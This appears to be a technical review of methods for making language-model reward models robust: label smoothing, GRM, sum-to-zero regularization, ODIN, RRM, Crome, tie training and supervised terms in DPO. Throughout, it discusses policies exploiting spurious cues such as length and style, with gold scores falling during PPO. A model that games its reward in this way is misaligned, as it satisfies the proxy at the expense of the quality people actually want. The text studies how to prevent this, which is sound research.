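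Zhu and colleagues analyze a simplified version of the rule that ties the labels for wins and losses together. Every margin then eventually returns to zero, so their guarantee for common pairs covers only a limited period of training. Their actual algorithm updates each label separately, which keeps the margins from returning to zero in the example.

The method ignores a rare pair whether its label is right or wrong, so it loses the benefit that Feldman found in memorizing rare examples. In a neural network, the method's effect on a pair depends on how quickly the network fits the pair, not how often the pair occurs. If the network already gives a wrong label a probability of 0.95 after one epoch, the label falls only to 0.965 and the error remains. A spurious cue that the network learns early also remains.

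To test the method on language models, Zhu and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to relabel Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on the new labels. With ordinary training, the models began to overfit after one or two epochs, while with smoothing the test loss kept falling until it levelled off. They also found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, which by itself prevents most increases in loss, so the smooth curves probably overstate the benefit of the softened labels.

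The policy test is fairer to ordinary training, because Zhu and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss for both methods. When they trained a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO, the true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps under the ordinary reward model but kept growing under the smoothed one. They report no loss of quality, and the main drawback is the extra epochs. The 6-billion-parameter model both labelled the data and scored the policy, so the test covers random label noise but not biases that labellers share.

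### The same doubt for every label

Plain label smoothing is simpler and fixes every label at 1 − ε from the start. With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. This keeps margins from growing without limit, but the method treats a lone label the same as one that hundreds of others support. In the bandit, arm 3 still ends up 2.20 ahead of arm 1, and the margin between arms 1 and 2 shrinks from its correct value of 1.00 to 0.78.

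In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) used label smoothing as a baseline and found no consistent benefit. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source fell by 0.6 points with 400,000 training pairs and by 0.3 points with 40,000. With 40,000 pairs, smoothing lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score from 64.5 to 61.1 but raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 68.2 to 72.1. Their printed formula for the smoothed loss has an error that would cancel the smoothing, so it is unclear exactly what they ran. These figures measure only the reward model's accuracy.

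### Keeping the ability to write text

Yang and colleagues' own method addresses a different problem, the distortion of pretrained features. A reward model starts as a pretrained network with a new, randomly initialized output layer. As training adjusts the network to suit this random layer, it can distort features the network learned from far more text than any preference dataset contains.

Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the original output layer, which predicts text, next to the new one, which computes the score. Both layers read the same hidden state, the list of features that the network computes for a response. The combined loss is

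(1 − α) · preference loss + α · text loss,

with α = 0.01 by default. The text loss is lower when the original layer gives the chosen responses a higher probability. A change to the features that helps to separate the training pairs but ruins the network's ability to write text now has a cost.

The table compares three ways of training a 2-billion-parameter reward model. With frozen features, training updates only the scoring layer. The "same source" test uses held-out pairs from the training collection. HHH-Alignment is a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

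| Training pairs | Test | Frozen features | Ordinary training | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Same source | 62.2% | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8% | 65.1% | 71.9% |
| 40,000 | Same source | 63.9% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| 400,000 | Same source | 63.8% | 72.1% | 73.2% |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

With 8,000 training pairs, ordinary training did worse on HHH-Alignment than leaving the features unchanged, which supports the idea that ordinary training distorts the features. As the number of pairs grew, GRM's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 2.9 points to 1.1 on pairs from the same source as the training data, but stayed between 6 and 9 points on HHH-Alignment. More training pairs therefore seem to replace some of the text loss's benefit, but not the part that helps on unfamiliar data.

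The results with 7-billion-parameter models also favour GRM on small datasets. Cutting the training data from 400,000 pairs to 40,000 lowered the RewardBench score from 76.3 to 68.2 with ordinary training, but only from 79.5 to 78.3 for a version of GRM with a simpler scoring layer. An ensemble of three ordinary models trained on the smaller dataset scored 69.3.

Yang and colleagues tried three kinds of text loss. Two were versions of the DPO loss, and the third trained the model to imitate the chosen responses. With 400,000 pairs, all three did about equally well. With 40,000 pairs, imitation scored highest on HHH-Alignment, at 78.7%, compared with 76.6% and 71.6% for the DPO losses. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the scores of four GRM versions of the smaller model ranged from 51.2 to 77.0, so small differences between benchmark averages mean little.

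They also tested policies, using reward models trained on 20,000 pairs labeled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses, the 7-billion-parameter GRM reached a gold score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model. In PPO without a KL penalty, the gold score fell early in training under the ordinary reward models but rose under GRM. With 25% of the labels reversed, the gold score under GRM still peaked above 1.0 and did not decline significantly. Taking the minimum score from three models also helped, but less.

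GRM did not clearly reduce accuracy, and it needs only one reward model. But the experiments with reversed labels tested only random errors, and the gold model had been trained on the full collection from which the 20,000 pairs came. The text loss also does not penalize a network for using a spurious cue. If the chosen responses are usually longer, training the network to imitate them preserves whatever features it uses to detect length.

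### Restraining extreme scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, also attribute the problem to the hidden states. They observe that the overall size of the output layer's weights stays close to its starting value during training, so larger margins must come from hidden states moving further apart. They argue that this spread makes scores unreliable on new text.

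Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

λ · (average score of all responses in the batch)².

The penalty has the same gradient for every score in the batch, although Hong and colleagues describe it as pushing back on each response in proportion to its score. Over many random batches, it limits the overall average score and, more weakly, the differences between pairs in their average score. A pair with scores of 10 and −10 adds nothing to the penalty. The method is thus a looser version of the one Eisenstein and colleagues used to fix the zero point of each pair. The spread of the hidden states shrank in the experiments, but the explanation for this is incomplete.

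In a simulation with 51,200 training pairs, Hong and colleagues tested reward models on new prompts, on responses from new language models, and on both together. The penalty gave the best agreement with the gold model in every test. Agreement fell more when the responses came from new models than when the prompts were new. For one ordinary reward model, the rank correlation with the gold scores was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the responses also came from new models. Dividing each margin by the size of the two scores, a stricter way to stop the scores from growing, did worse than ordinary training in every test, which suggests that the size of a score carries useful information.

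The drawback is visible on RM-Bench, where a pair is easy if the better response has the more elaborate style and hard if the worse response does. The table shows results for 8-billion-parameter models trained on the Skywork pairs.

| Penalty weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
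| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

With the largest penalty, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on hard pairs and fell by 6.5 on easy ones, and the average did not change. The model apparently relied less on style, which lowers accuracy when style favors the correct answer. The trade-off may still be worthwhile for training a policy, since a policy can change its style more easily than improve its content.

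Hong and colleagues also tested policies trained with RLOO, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. In the simulation, the gold score stopped improving in the second half of training under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under the regularized one. In the experiment with the Skywork reward models, GPT-4 judged the policies' answers, with a correction for length. The win rate was 8.41% with the ordinary reward model and 9.02% with the regularized one, which the abstract reports as a 7% increase. Average answer length differed far more, at 2,180 with the ordinary model and 1,337 with the regularized one. But the ordinary reward model was a public release from another team, so other differences in training may have contributed to these results.

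This kind of penalty doesn't help everywhere. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, tested a related penalty that pulls the scores in each pair towards zero, with weights up to 0.1. It also tested dividing each reward by the logarithm of the response's length. Neither helped, and the final recipe leaves both out. None of these experiments shows how sum-to-zero penalties perform with only a few thousand pairs.

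### Why general regularization keeps a common cue

More epochs, dropout and weight decay cannot stop a reward model from learning a cue that predicts the labels throughout the data. In the cooking data, a bonus for length lowers the loss on held-out pairs as well as on training pairs, so a developer who chooses settings by held-out loss will keep the bonus.

Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, can even make the model depend relatively more on a cue like length. Suppose length differs in every pair, while a useful food-safety warning appears in only one response in 1% of pairs. The longer response wins 80% of the time, and so does the response with the warning. If the model fits each cue separately without weight decay, both get a bonus of 1.39. With a penalty of 0.005 times the square of each weight, the bonus for length falls only to 1.31, because length affects the loss on every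 pair, while the bonus for the warning falls to 0.24.

Dropout doesn't prevent a reward model from learning length as a cue, because length still predicts the label whichever parts of the network remain switched on. Training for more epochs makes the model fit the cue more exactly. Stopping early doesn't avoid the problem either, because a cue that predicts the label in the same direction in most pairs drives a large share of the first updates. Averaging the weights of several reward models also preserves a cue that every run learns.

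More data from the same source doesn't help, for reasons that *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) summarizes from earlier theoretical work. The paper divides the differences between two responses into core features, which determine the preference, and spurious features, which don't. A spurious feature can predict the winner directly, or it can correlate with a core feature, so that the reward model attributes some of the core feature's effect to it. For example, cooks who know the answer may also write more. Both relationships are properties of the data source, so they persist even with unlimited comparisons from it.

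To remove the cue, a developer has to either specify the feature and train the model to ignore it, or add data in which that feature no longer predicts the label.

### A separate output for length

*ODIN* (2024) takes the direct approach for length. The reward model has two output layers on one network, one for quality and one for length. It learns the preference labels from the sum of the two scores, and an additional loss separates them:

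|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length.

This term is lowest when the length score tracks length perfectly and the quality score is uncorrelated with length. Another term pushes the two layers' weights to be perpendicular. After training, the developer discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on 22,065 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. In 66% of these comparisons, the chosen response was the longer one.

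| Reward model | Accuracy overall | Chosen response longer | Chosen response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The overall loss of 0.9 points is small, and some loss is unavoidable when a model stops using a cue that predicts the labels. More surprisingly, the last column shows that the quality score was still wrong more often than right when people chose the shorter response, even though its correlation with length was only −0.03. One possible reason is that the training measures correlation across a batch of different prompts, so the correlation can be zero even if the longer of two responses to the same prompt tends to score higher. Longer answers may also contain more of what people value.

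Policies trained on ODIN's quality score did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model. Because the judge, GPT-4, also favours long answers, the researchers compared policies at similar average lengths. ODIN's policies scored higher at 210 tokens or more, with both PPO and a simpler algorithm. The competing runs, some of which capped the reward or penalised each token, had a larger tuning budget. In a small study, eight students also preferred ODIN's answers to those of policies trained with the length penalty. ODIN's policies kept their scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

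The method works for length because a program can count tokens. Separating vagueness or flattery in the same way would require a reliable way to measure each, and the experiments didn't test such features.

### Pairs that break the correlation

*RRM* (2024) adds training pairs that use responses to other prompts, without changing the network. If the prompt asks about sticky rice, for example, one kind of added pair combines an answer about rice with a long, well-formatted answer about tax returns, and labels the rice answer as better. Another kind combines two answers to other prompts and labels them a tie, because neither helps with the rice. A bonus for length or formatting alone doesn't help predict the labels of these pairs.

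If the longer response wins 80% of the original pairs and half of an equal number of ties, it wins 65% overall. For a model whose only input is length, the best-fitting bonus then falls from 1.39 to 0.62. A real network could respond differently, because it can distinguish on-topic responses from off-topic ones. It might learn to ignore length in answers about tax returns and still reward it in answers about rice.

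*RRM* reports gains in the reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policies. The method doesn't require a list of spurious features, but it does require training on many more pairs. *RRM* also suggests filtering the added pairs and matching their responses more closely on superficial features to make the pairs more informative.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the pairs added in *RRM* as unrelated to the question. Its own method, Crome, has a language model write more targeted pairs by altering answers based on a predefined list of the attributes that make an answer good. According to *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026), RRM weakens the influence of spurious attributes, while Crome strengthens the influence of attributes that matter. Crome's developers also report better policies than with standard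 training, though this result depends on the list of attributes being correct.

Paraphrases can serve the same purpose. Wu and colleagues, who had shown how easily rewording changes a reward model's ranking, trained one to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same response. This roughly halved the drop in accuracy that their edits caused on RewardBench's difficult chat questions, and it also helped against other kinds of edits. Outputs from a policy aligned with this model won up to 59% of comparisons against outputs from a policy aligned with a standard reward model. Ye et al. (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, instead train the reward model's features to be insensitive to shortcuts. They also report better accuracy on unfamiliar tasks and policies that depend less on the shortcuts.

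### Training on ties

A tie can target one feature precisely if its two responses are equally good and differ only in that feature. In the cooking data, a developer could pair a good answer with a padded version of itself and count each as the winner half the time. For a margin m, the average loss on the tie is

−½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest at m = 0. Its slope is σ(m) − ½. If the model already scores the two answers equally, the tie changes nothing. If it favours the padded one by 1.39, the slope is 0.30, and training reduces the gap.

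Since many ties have little effect, Moya and colleagues developed Selective Tie Learning to pick the useful ones. It first trains a model on the ordinary pairs, then uses that model to score every candidate tie and keeps those with the largest margins in either direction, where the model's scores for two equally good responses differ most. It then trains a new model on the original pairs plus the selected ties. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie with margin m is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), so a tie with a margin of 2 has about 12 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.5.

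They tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two tasks. In the first, the model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and a fixed random term determined which was better, while seven irrelevant fields, such as the building's age, correlated with quality in the training data. In the second, the safer of two responses was always better, and in the training data it usually contained more of a certain emoji. The test data reversed both correlations.

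| Task | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

Accuracy was higher with 300 selected ties for hotels and 500 for emojis than with 750 random ones. A more compute-intensive selection rule, which estimates how each tie would change the whole model, did about as well on hotels and worse on emojis.

These results measure how often the model ranks the right option higher, not the quality of the answers it writes. They come from test data where the cue is misleading. The main experiments include no accuracy figures for data where the cue still helps, so the accuracy lost by giving up the cue is unknown. Selecting ties avoids training on the rest of the pool, but scoring them requires an extra round of training.

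Making ties is the harder problem. The researchers could remove an emoji or swap a field in a hotel profile without changing anything else, but removing vagueness or flattery from a real answer is likely to change its quality. Auditors face the same difficulty when they edit responses. If padding makes an answer slightly worse, labeling the padded and unpadded versions a tie teaches the model to ignore that flaw.

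### A supervised loss for the policy

A developer can also protect the policy directly. In the earlier example with three responses, the only comparison ranked a above b, and a policy that split its output between a and the worthless c fitted the DPO loss perfectly. Liu and colleagues add a second term that rewards imitation of the chosen responses:

DPO loss − ηβ · average of log π(y_c).

In the example, −log π(a) is 0.69 for the even split and zero for a policy that always writes a, so the combined loss rules out c. Changing β in ordinary DPO would not rule out c, because β affects only the size of each update, while the new term also changes its direction.

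The formula comes from a cautious way of choosing a policy. For each policy, Liu and colleagues find the reward function that minimizes the loss on the preference data plus η times the policy's advantage over a baseline. When several reward functions fit the data about equally well, this selects one that gives the policy a low advantage. They then choose the policy that does best under its own worst-case reward function, with a KL penalty.

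Finding the worst case for every policy would be impractical. Under certain conditions, however, finding the worst case and choosing the best policy can be done in either order, so a developer can start from the known formula for the best policy under a given reward function. Substituting that formula cancels the normalizing sums and leaves −β · log π for the baseline's responses. If the baseline consists of the chosen responses, this term is the ordinary supervised loss.

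Liu and colleagues prove that the regret of the cautious method, compared with any policy that the data cover well, shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N preference pairs. The data do not have to cover bad responses, but the bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 5 this factor is about 22,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a small dataset.

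Regularized Preference Optimization adds a supervised term to DPO, with one coefficient to tune and no separate reward model. The experiments tested it on policies, using the data and starting models of two Zephyr chat models. The probability of the chosen responses dropped substantially during ordinary DPO training, and the supervised term greatly reduced the drop. The resulting policies also did better than policies trained with ordinary DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, two benchmarks of open-ended answers.

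The supervised term keeps the policy close to responses that people chose, including any traits those responses share. In the cooking data, the chosen answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs, so a policy that imitates chosen answers will also learn to write longer ones.
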